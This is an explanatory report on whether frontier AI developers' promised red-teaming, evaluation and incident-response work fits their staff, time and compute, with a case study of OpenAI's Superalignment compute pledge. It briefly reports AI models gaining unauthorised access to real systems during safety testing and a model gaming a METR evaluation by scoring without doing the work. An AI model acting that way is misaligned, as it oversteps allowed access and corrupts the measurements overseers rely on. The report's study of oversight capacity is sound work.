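# When AI developers promise more safety work than their staff and time allow

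## What do frontier AI developers promise, and what does keeping a promise take?

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind) are the best known. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also train large models, as do companies outside the United States such as Mistral AI in France and Zhipu.ai in China. Governments and researchers worry that these models could help people build weapons or break into computer systems, or could escape their operators' control.

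Since 2023, frontier AI developers have made safety commitments, which are public statements that they will do specified safety work. Much of that work is of three kinds. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model or its safeguards to find failures. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. Incident response means detecting, containing, reporting and repairing a failure. All of this work requires skilled staff, calendar time, computing power and access to the model, which together make up a developer's capacity for safety work.

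### Where the promises appear

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts red-team all major public releases of new models more powerful than any then on the market. They also agreed to publish a report on each significant release and to reward outsiders who find weaknesses. The red-teaming was to cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical machinery, self-replication and social bias, so it needed more than one kind of specialist. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not say how the results would affect a decision to release. Nor did they say whether outside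 experts would see the final version of a model or an earlier one, which matters for capacity because work on the final version has to be done just before launch.

Sixteen companies made a longer set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The policy archive AGORA keeps the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The companies also agreed to assign "sufficient resources" to the work but did not specify an amount.

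By December 2025, twelve developers had published a frontier AI safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had set conditions for halting a release, eight had set conditions for halting development, and seven had addressed elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability during a test. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Developers usually report test results in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

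METR, a research nonprofit, is one of the external evaluators, which are organizations outside the developers that test their models. Among other things, it measures how long a task a model can finish on its own. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive the people overseeing them, SecureBio tests models' knowledge of virology, and Irregular tests their hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that do similar work.

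Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to the models they test. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that its evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements and that it reviews and approves what they publish. It offers to pay all of them regardless of their results, though some decline. METR has accepted model access and free usage from several developers. The terms can improve. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR obtained more non-public information and more editorial independence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI than outside evaluators had in earlier projects.

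### Inputs, processes and results

Safety commitments differ in what exactly the developer undertakes to deliver, and the difference decides how far anyone can check them.

A promised input is an amount of a resource, such as computing power ("compute"). In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort".

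A promised process is work the developer says it will do, usually by a stated point. Google says in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that it will "conduct a critical capability assessment prior to the first external deployment" of a new frontier model. The assessment compares the model's abilities with levels at which Google thinks a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Google makes an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers.

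When a developer promises a result, it promises that a certain condition will hold. Signers of the Seoul commitments agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI similarly promises not to release a model with certain dangerous abilities until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk.

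An auditor with the right records can check an input promise against capacity with simple arithmetic. For OpenAI's promise, the auditor would need to know how much computing power the company had secured by July 2023 and how much the team later used. Checking a process promise takes more estimation. The auditor has to break the assessment into tasks, estimate the expert-days and machine-hours each needs, and compare the total with what the company set aside.

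An auditor cannot add up in advance the work that a promised result will take. Pushing a risk below a threshold takes more or less work depending on how dangerous the model turns out to be and how well the safeguards hold, and nobody knows either before testing begins. A weak model may need no safeguards, while no amount of work may be enough for a very capable one. OpenAI faced this uncertainty in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. After a few days of evaluations, it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The amount of work the promise might require therefore changed within a week.

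A developer that is short of staff can keep a promised result by holding the model back. It can also accept weaker evidence that the risk is low, so that the promise appears kept despite the shortage. Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", so this can happen without bad faith. An auditor can still examine the testing behind the developer's conclusion, which is a process rather than a result.

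Anthropic has moved away from promising some results on its own. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

### Red-teaming, step by step

A red team begins by deciding whom to imitate and what harm to attempt. That takes people who know the field, such as virologists or professional hackers, and some of the knowledge they need is secret.

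The developer then has to give evaluators access to the model. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute asks for a "helpful only" version, which answers any request, even a harmful one, alongside the version the public will use. The Institute also wants to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further. Only the developer can grant this access, so access limits the work at this step.

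The next step is red-teaming, or attacking the model. Experts at the AI Security Institute sometimes work through the steps of a fixed scenario, such as a particular crime. At other times they start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model can take it. Skilled people's hours limit how much of this work gets done. The Institute reports that red-teaming often covers a narrower set of areas than automated testing, and that its testers usually try each scenario only once. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

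The developer then repairs what the red team found, and the red team should attack again. Calendar time is the main limit on this last step, and a fixed release date probably shortens it before any other.

### Pre-deployment evaluation, step by step

Evaluation overlaps with red-teaming but has more stages, and more of them run on machines.

1. Preparation. Specialists work out how a model could contribute to harm, set thresholds and write the tests. The AI Security Institute does this before it receives a model, down to a draft of the final report, because testers often face time pressure afterwards. The scarce resource is specialist staff.
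2. Handover. The developer picks a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training, and gives it to the testers. Access is the limit, and so is time, since the version closest to the released product exists last.
3. Automated tests. Computers put large sets of questions and tasks to the model and grade most of the answers. The Institute allows a few days for this, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Computing power and calendar time set the pace.
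4. Elicitation. Testers rework their prompts, give the model tools or train it further, to see what it can do at its best. The Institute plans one to two weeks for tests that include this manual work. People and time are the limits, and the work has no natural end. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.
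5. Deeper tests, if earlier results are worrying. These include full expert red-teaming and experiments with human volunteers, and can take several weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched, gives the example of novices who simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. Recruiting and supervising such people takes staff and time that no extra computing power can replace.
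6. Decision and publication. At OpenAI a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board provides oversight. Senior people's time is the limit here. The developer then writes the system card.

The durations in this list are planning figures for what the AI Security Institute calls its "ideal end state". The institute considers the scheme a work in progress, and actual tests may take longer or get less time.

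A lack of computing power can prevent outsiders from running a test. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, which anyone can download and alter, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it through further training. Testing this required infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major laboratories have. So OpenAI ran the test internally and asked outside assessors to review the method and results. The review took several weeks and led to changes in the final version. Such reviews find errors, but the developer is still the only party that has run the test.

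### Incident response, step by step

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles safety incidents. OpenAI may learn of a problem from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether it counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. Response teams investigate the cause and the extent of the damage and, where necessary, contain it. Engineers then make a lasting repair. Meanwhile, the company checks whether the law requires it to report the incident, and by when.

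The developer usually has the access it needs because it runs its own systems. Monitoring uses computing power continuously. The other steps need staff who can drop their current work, and some repairs need both staff and computing power. In October 2024 plans that remain on its policy page, Anthropic expected to retrain and test its filters after someone found a new jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). If it could not fix the vulnerability immediately, it would adjust the model's prompting in the meantime.

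Because a company cannot schedule incidents as it does evaluations, it needs a reserve to respond to them, meaning capacity left over after planned work. As a hypothetical example, suppose a release is ten working days away and the promised tests need 60 expert-days. Eight qualified testers can supply 80, which leaves a reserve of 20. If an incident then occupies three of the testers for the whole period, only 50 expert-days remain, 10 fewer than the tests need. The coverage ratio, meaning the capacity available in the time allowed divided by the capacity the promise needs, drops from 1.33 to 0.83. The developer cannot keep the promise in full when this ratio is below 1.

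A developer is overcommitted when it has promised work that needs more capacity than it has assigned to that work. This can happen in good faith, for example when a developer announces a test before anyone has tried to run it.

### Three explanations of an unkept promise

The term "overcommitment" describes the gap between promised and completed safety work but doesn't explain it. The developer may have had too little capacity, it may have had enough but used it for something else, or nobody may yet know how to do the work.

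Too little capacity is the most likely explanation for an unkept promise when the right specialists were all busy on promised safety work, vacancies stayed open despite serious attempts to fill them, and staff shortages delayed tests or reduced their scope. The developer can fix this by hiring or training staff, paying outsiders, or promising less.

If capacity went elsewhere, the records should instead show that the company owned the computing power or employed the people, that somebody asked for them, and that somebody with authority said no or did not answer. Half a dozen people familiar with the OpenAI team told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the computing power promised in 2023. If that is right, an auditor would have needed internal allocation records to find the problem, because total ownership figures alone could not have revealed it. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy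 that some safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and hopes that publishing its goals will help such work get its share of resources. Hiring more people does little good when capacity is being diverted, since management can redirect the new staff as well.

Where no method exists, safety work fails even with ample resources. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI and no guarantee of finding one, so a fully funded team might still have failed. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its techniques could not confidently predict a safety margin mentioned in its own policy. Signs of a missing method include careful attempts that ended without an answer, similar failures at other well-funded organisations, and disagreement among independent experts over what a valid test would be. The remedy is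 research, with caution about releasing the model in the meantime.

Shortage and diversion are the hardest to tell apart, but it helps to know which resource was lacking. Computing power moves easily between projects, so a developer that trained a large new model while its safety team waited for machines chose to put the model first. Specialists are less interchangeable, because a company cannot quickly turn a product engineer into a virologist. Lack of time is the most ambiguous complaint, because a release date is a fixed constraint for an external evaluator, but the developer usually sets that date and can move it.

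Much of the evidence is in staffing plans, computing logs and project calendars that outsiders do not normally see. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), a paper on the Seoul commitments, says developers could disclose some of it: which internal and external groups will test a model, what resources and support they will have, and how many weeks or months they will get.

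## How can promised work exceed the staff and time available?

A developer can become overcommitted through a series of promises that each looked reasonable. Each release adds promised work, while the number of people who can do it grows slowly. The staffing figures in this section are hypothetical and illustrate how quickly the work can outgrow the staff.

Suppose a developer employs twelve evaluators who each work 46 weeks a year. Together they supply 12 × 46 = 552 person-weeks. If the tests promised for each release need 60 person-weeks, eight releases use 480, or 87% of the year's capacity, and leave a reserve of 72. Ten releases need 600 person-weeks, or 109% of capacity, so the team cannot finish the work even though the promise for each release has not changed.

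Longer tests have the same effect. If each release really takes 75 person-weeks instead of 60, eight releases also need 600.

### The weeks before a release

A team with enough staff time over a full year can still have too little just before a launch. If the developer hands over a near-final model two weeks before launch, twelve evaluators can supply only 24 person-weeks of work. The promised tests need 60, so the coverage ratio is 24 ÷ 60 = 0.4. Free time in earlier months does not help, because the near-final model did not exist yet.

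The developer could close this gap in three ways. It could give the twelve evaluators five weeks instead of two, which would supply the 60 person-weeks needed. It could employ 30 evaluators, but eight releases a year would use only 35% of their 1,380 person-weeks, and most finance departments would eventually try to cut the team. Or it could do some of the work before the two weeks begin, by writing tests in advance and trying them on earlier checkpoints. The twelve evaluators would then have to finish 36 of the 60 person-weeks beforehand. That is plausible for preparation but much less so for elicitation or red-teaming, where results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the final model.

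Late training shortens the testing window further. Suppose the plan allowed four weeks for testing, which gave a coverage ratio of 0.8, and training overran by two weeks. If the launch date doesn't move, the ratio falls to 0.4 even with the same staff.

### Why delays start before a team is full

At 87% use, the illustrative team seems to have room for unexpected work. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why such work may still wait a long time. In the simplest model:

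average wait = average service time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Service time is how long a job takes once someone starts it, and u is the share of capacity in use. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* derives, u ÷ (1 − u) is the average number of jobs in the system, counting the one in progress. A new job finds that many ahead of it on average, and each needs one average service time to clear. For jobs that take a week on average, the results are:

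| Share of capacity in use | Average wait before work starts | Chance of waiting more than ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 week | under 1% |
| 80% | 4 weeks | 11% |
| 90% | 9 weeks | 33% |
| 95% | 19 weeks | 58% |

A team that goes from 80% to 95% of its capacity takes on about a fifth more work, but the average wait becomes almost five times as long. At 100% the formula gives no finite answer, because a team with no spare time never catches up after a bad week.

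*M/M/1 Waiting Line* lists strict conditions for this result: random arrivals, exponentially distributed service times (many short jobs and a few very long ones), a single server, an unlimited supply of customers, and service in order of arrival. The model also requires unlimited waiting space and a workload below capacity.

Safety teams don't meet most of these conditions, and some of the differences shorten the wait. Developers schedule releases, so work arrives less randomly than the model assumes. Standard test suites take fairly predictable amounts of time, and if every job took the same time, the average wait would halve. Jobs would also wait much less with twelve interchangeable evaluators than with one who was busy for the same share of the time, because a new job would wait only when all twelve were busy. But evaluators often aren't interchangeable, and if a company has only one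 virologist, the single-server model is a fair description of the work that requires one.

Incidents can also arrive in bunches, and urgent ones are handled first, so everything else waits longer. A team that handles eight or ten large jobs a year may see results far from any long-run average. The exact waits in the table are therefore a poor forecast for a safety team, but when work is irregular, waits generally rise steeply as staff time nears full use.

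The queueing model also assumes that jobs wait as long as necessary, which may not happen in a real release. When a launch date arrives, a team that is behind may cut the number of test runs, leave out a risk area or accept a first round of elicitation as good enough. An outsider would then see an on-time release with little testing and no sign of a queue.

Organisation theorists call a reserve "slack", which Richard Cyert and James March described in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) as a cushion that helps companies absorb shocks. Slack is easy to cut because companies see its cost in every month's payroll but see its benefit only in an emergency.

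People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar ones ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. They proposed basing estimates on how comparable projects had turned out. A developer following this advice would budget its next evaluation from the person-weeks that the last several took, including overruns.

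AI companies have missed their own deadlines. Google's chief executive said the flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June 2026, but the company had still not released it in early September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI published its full safety framework six months after its self-imposed deadline. Neither delay proves a planning error, because the company may have chosen to do something else first.

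### Counting the same people twice

A developer can make two promises that are each fully staffed and still be unable to keep both. Suppose four hacking specialists must test each new model for two weeks before release, and the incident plan also relies on the same four people for two weeks. Each job needs eight person-weeks and has eight available, a coverage ratio of 1. If an incident happens during release testing, the two jobs together need 16 person-weeks but only eight are available, so the ratio is 0.5.

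How often incident response and release testing need the same specialists at once depends on whether incidents tend to happen during releases. Suppose each kind of work occupies the specialists in 20% of weeks. If their timing is unrelated, they clash in 20% × 20% = 4% of weeks, or about two weeks in a 46-week year. If every incident occurs during release testing, they clash in 20% of weeks, or about nine, which is five times as many as a manager who assumed the timing was unrelated would expect.

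Some of this work will probably overlap, because a new model brings unfamiliar behaviour and, once public, many new users trying to break its safeguards. Testing is also dangerous, because evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

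Anthropic had similar trouble. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on July 30 the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without safeguards against hacking, and a misconfigured test environment at a third party let them reach the internet. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of another Claude model. A few cases from one summer cannot establish how strongly incidents and releases are correlated, but they show that testing can cause emergencies that take staff away from testing.

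Several developers' plans can also rely on the same outside evaluator. Anthropic said it was planning to have METR review the incidents independently, and METR also tests new models for several developers. A developer looking only at its own schedule can reasonably count on METR, but it can't tell from that schedule whether METR has enough people when several developers need its help in the same month.

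Model access can also run short. Researchers told Axios that they often share one connection to a model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Five organisations sharing a connection can therefore do less testing than five with separate connections.

### Why the promises keep coming

A safety promise can reassure governments, customers and job applicants as soon as a developer announces it, but the promised testing is not due until months later. Unless the developer has to reserve staff for the work before the announcement, making the promise requires almost no resources.

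Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks recruits who chose the company because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls this a "Race to the Top" and considers it a strong counterweight to commercial pressure. It may well spread good practices, but it could also reward a company for announcing a practice before hiring anyone to carry it out, since applicants can read the announcement but not the staffing plan.

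Gallagher, whose organisation, the Midas Project, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, is more pessimistic. She cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies will drop such policies when they become inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers behind expensive training runs will not tolerate promises that reduce returns. She also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" it created to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Most of Gallagher's cases involve companies that reinterpreted, ignored or rewrote a rule, so they are better evidence of developers putting other goals first than of developers running out of staff.

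Competition also affects how much time developers have for testing. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In six weeks, the twelve evaluators in the example would supply 72 person-weeks, slightly more than one full evaluation needs. A delay with time for only one full evaluation can therefore hurt a developer's competitive position. Google's reputation suffered when its flagship model was late. The head of AI at Meta publicly mocked it, and industry insiders questioned whether Google could catch up.

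Despite rivals' dates, a developer still has some control over its own schedule. Anthropic accepted that six-week delay to the pretraining of its next model to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). It also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models' abilities to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Over a year, 100 people supply 4,600 person-weeks, more than eight times the illustrative team's total. Engineers cannot all become evaluators immediately, but a transfer on that scale suggests that at least some safety capacity depends on management's priorities rather than on the job market.

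### More releases and longer tests

*Plotting AI model release cadence*, an analysis from June 2026, looked at major frontier models released since early 2023 and found that two of five developers were speeding up. It counted 13 models from Anthropic, 11 from OpenAI, 8 from Google, 7 from Meta and 5 from DeepSeek. Even Anthropic averaged fewer than four a year, well below the eight in the example. At four a year, the illustrative team would use only 43% of its annual capacity but would still have a coverage ratio of 0.4 in a two-week window. A developer with a moderate release schedule is therefore more likely to fall short in the last weeks before a launch than over the year as a whole.

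Counting only major models leaves out a lot of work. Google released four Flash models, which are designed to be fast and cheap, within 106 days in 2026. If each needed the full 60 person-weeks, the illustrative team would have about 182 person-weeks available and need 240, a ratio of 0.76. A smaller model may justify lighter testing, particularly if it resembles one the company has already examined, but someone still has to decide whether the two are similar enough.

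Each evaluation also tends to require more work over time. Developers and researchers used to rely heavily on fixed sets of questions, but models now reach top scores so quickly that tests meant to last for years become useless in months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Specialists then have to write harder tests. The testing company EquiStamp received a request for a version of a hacking test in which models must exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

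The newer tests also take longer to run and to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examined a test that required an AI agent to do original machine-learning research and write a paper. The agent delegated work to other agents 79 times, and together they generated 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Long runs are expensive, so evaluators can afford fewer repetitions, which makes it harder to tell ability from luck. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had dropped dramatically, but the overall cost of testing models had stayed level or risen.

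Some problems may also need more calendar time to appear. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) argues that failures involving long tasks, memory or groups of agents are harder to find in short tests. It proposes a mandatory wait before a company could use a new model internally, starting at a minimum of ten days and possibly rising to 90 eventually. These numbers are suggestions, not measurements of how long such failures take to emerge.

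More time does not fix every test. In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own, but the model kept finding ways to score well without doing the work. The resulting estimates ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, and METR dismissed them as meaningless. Extra staff might have caught more of the cheating, but if the test no longer measures the ability, evaluators need a new method.

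### How far AI tools can close the gap

If AI agents can now do much of the testing, a calculation based on human person-weeks may exaggerate the shortage. This is a reasonable objection for work that runs on machines. *A2Eval* (2026), which automates tests of AI models meant to control robots, cut the time needed to evaluate one large model from 412.9 hours to 89.4. In trials on three smaller models, scores from its automatically built testing procedure were within about 3% of the reference scores on average. These were not safety tests, and nobody in them was trying to hide anything, but much of a safety evaluation also consists of setting up tasks, running them and scoring the answers.

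Software can speed up preparation too. Transect, which the UK AI Security Institute helped develop, lets coding assistants draft the instructions for analysing a test and point out missing information. Experts then supply that information and review the definitions.

Reading the results is harder to delegate. Pilditch and colleagues write that reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the volume of records and the pace of releases. Transect therefore uses language models to label what an agent was doing at each stage, with links to the original record. The labels help reviewers decide where to look, but they can be wrong, and a model acting as judge may overstate its confidence. Even when several judges agree, they may share the same mistake, so someone has to compare their labels with an expert's. In Pilditch and colleagues' scheme, the human reviewer remains responsible for deciding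 what the evidence supports.

Other steps wait for people outside the test. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), researchers asked an AI agent to build a simple phone app and submit it to Apple's App Store. The agent finished in about 45 minutes, then spent ten days checking whether Apple had reviewed the app. The checking cost roughly $975 of the $1,000 total. People had to step in five times, mostly because of Apple's rules, the researchers' approval requirement or a software crash. Safety testing has similar waits, such as for experiments with human volunteers and for the leadership's decision on release.

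The effect on the coverage ratio depends on how much of the work AI tools can speed up. In the earlier example, a release needs 60 person-weeks of work. If AI tools could speed up 36 of them by the factor of 4.6 that *A2Eval* achieved for machine time, that part would take about 8 person-weeks. The other 24 would still require people at their normal pace, so the whole evaluation would take 32. Ten releases a year would then use 58% of the team's capacity instead of 109%. In the two-week window, the coverage ratio would rise from 0.4 to 0.75. Even if the tools finished their part instantly, the ratio would reach only 1, with no reserve for an incident.

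This calculation may overstate how much automation helps, because making tests easier to run encourages developers to run more of them. Evaluators can run many agents in parallel, and someone has to check the records from each additional run. AI tools may also help developers build and release models faster, which would increase the need for tests along with the capacity to run them. However, the 24 person-weeks are an assumption, and better tools could reduce them. A developer that relies on automation to keep its promises could test the assumption by recording how many hours its experts still spend on each evaluation after it adopts the tools.

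## Did OpenAI's alignment team get the computing power it was promised?

OpenAI's Superalignment team existed from July 2023 to May 2024. People familiar with its work say it never got close to the 20% of computing power that the company had announced. OpenAI never defined the 20%, so it is harder to establish whether the company broke its promise. If OpenAI's computing capacity triples every year, the largest plausible reading of the pledge requires forty times as much computing power as the smallest.

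### The wording of the pledge

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They wanted to solve the main technical problems of controlling superhuman AI within four years. They planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

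OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways on the same page. Near the top, it announced the new team and, in the same sentence, pledged 20% to "this effort", which many readers would take to mean the team. Further down, it pledged the same 20% "over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. It also called the team its main research bet there, but said it expected many other teams to contribute.

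The phrase "over the next four years" probably describes when OpenAI would use the computing power, but some readers could take it to include future purchases. The South China Morning Post blurred the two meanings when it reported that the company was dedicating 20% of the power "it has secured over the next four years". "Secured" is also vague. OpenAI's finance chief writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that companies must commit to top computing capacity years in advance, so the power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 may have included chips it would not receive until much later.

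### What the team reportedly received

Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) gave the fullest account of the shortfall, based on about half a dozen anonymous sources. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and the team's allocation was far below 20%. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but the company's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

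The team did complete some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team began having trouble getting computing power. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. If so, OpenAI may have announced the pledge without ever budgeting for it.

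Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 people, and reassigned those who remained.

Two former employees have described the problem under their own names, though neither gave a figure. Leike wrote after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". William Saunders told the Senate in September 2024 that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed (Saunders, 2024).

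In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a New Yorker investigation of Altman that drew on memos by OpenAI staff, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). According to Tech Brew's summary, they found that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. Older chips do less work. If the team's chips were a third as fast as OpenAI's average chip, for example, 2% of the chips would supply only about 0.7% of the computing power.

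### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI did not comment to Kahn. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded to Leike's criticism in a public post. They thanked him and wrote that safety work had to keep pace with each new model, emphasising rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes reports that the company said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm. That may have brought alignment researchers closer to the models they needed to study, but it also left no single team whose computing use could be checked against OpenAI's pledge.

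In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what the real percentage was. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise "over multiple years", in NDTV's paraphrase. OpenAI also wrote that it had always meant the pledge for safety work across the company, not for one team. In an August 1 post, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, Altman likewise described a commitment of at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

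The 2023 announcement supports part of this defence. OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so computing power used by another team could count toward the pledge. But OpenAI pledged the computing power for superintelligence alignment, not safety in general. It described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to prevent misuse. Counting those efforts toward the 20% would let the company meet the pledge partly with work it was already doing.

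It is unclear how much superintelligence research continued after the team closed. According to Tech Brew, when The New Yorker asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or similar catastrophes, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." This reply is weak evidence that nobody was doing such research, but it suggests that the work no longer clearly belonged to any team.

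### How much computing 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% in each year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the computing power in the fourth year.

To compare these possibilities, let S be the computing OpenAI could do in one year with the capacity it had secured by July 2023. If that capacity triples every year, the company has S + 3S + 9S + 27S = 40S over four years. The table shows how much computing the pledge would require on each reading. The last column gives the team's coverage ratio for the first year if the team was the pledge's only recipient and received 1% to 2% of S.

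| Reading of the pledge | Owed over four years | Owed in the first year | Coverage ratio in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all capacity, including later purchases | 8S | 0.2S | 0.05–0.1 |
| 20% of the 2023 level each year | 0.8S | 0.2S | 0.05–0.1 |
| 5% of the 2023 level each year | 0.2S | 0.05S | 0.2–0.4 |
| 1% of the 2023 level for three years, then 17% | 0.2S | 0.01S | 1–2 |

The total ranges from 0.2S to 8S, a fortyfold difference. An allocation of 1% to 2% would fall far short of a schedule of equal yearly amounts, even one of only 5% a year. If the reported percentage referred to OpenAI's growing total instead of the 2023 level, the team would have received somewhat more. But even if capacity tripled smoothly over the year, the team would have received at most about 0.7 times the amount in the 5% schedule.

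The reported allocation would be sufficient only under the schedule that leaves most of the computing power until the fourth year. That schedule makes some sense, because the team planned to build its automated researcher before scaling it up. However, OpenAI closed the team more than three years before the pledge period was due to end. If the pledge also covered other teams, OpenAI would have until July 2027 to provide the rest.

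Tripling is a realistic assumption. Friar puts OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electrical power of its data centres, at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Another tripling would bring it to nearly 6 gigawatts. Outside forecasts for the end of 2026 are 5 to 6 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Newer chips also do more work for each unit of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. At that rate, the four-year total would be 85S instead of 40S, and 20% of it would be 17S. The largest reading would then be 85 times the smallest.

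OpenAI's computing power has grown so fast that a fixed share of its 2023 level is now a small part of the total. By Epoch AI's tentative estimates, 20% of the company's capacity at the end of 2023 would be about 20,000 H100 equivalents. That was about 5% of OpenAI's computing power a year later and 1.2% by the end of 2025. Measured in electrical power, the 2025 share would be 2.1%, so the choice of unit changes the result by almost a factor of two.

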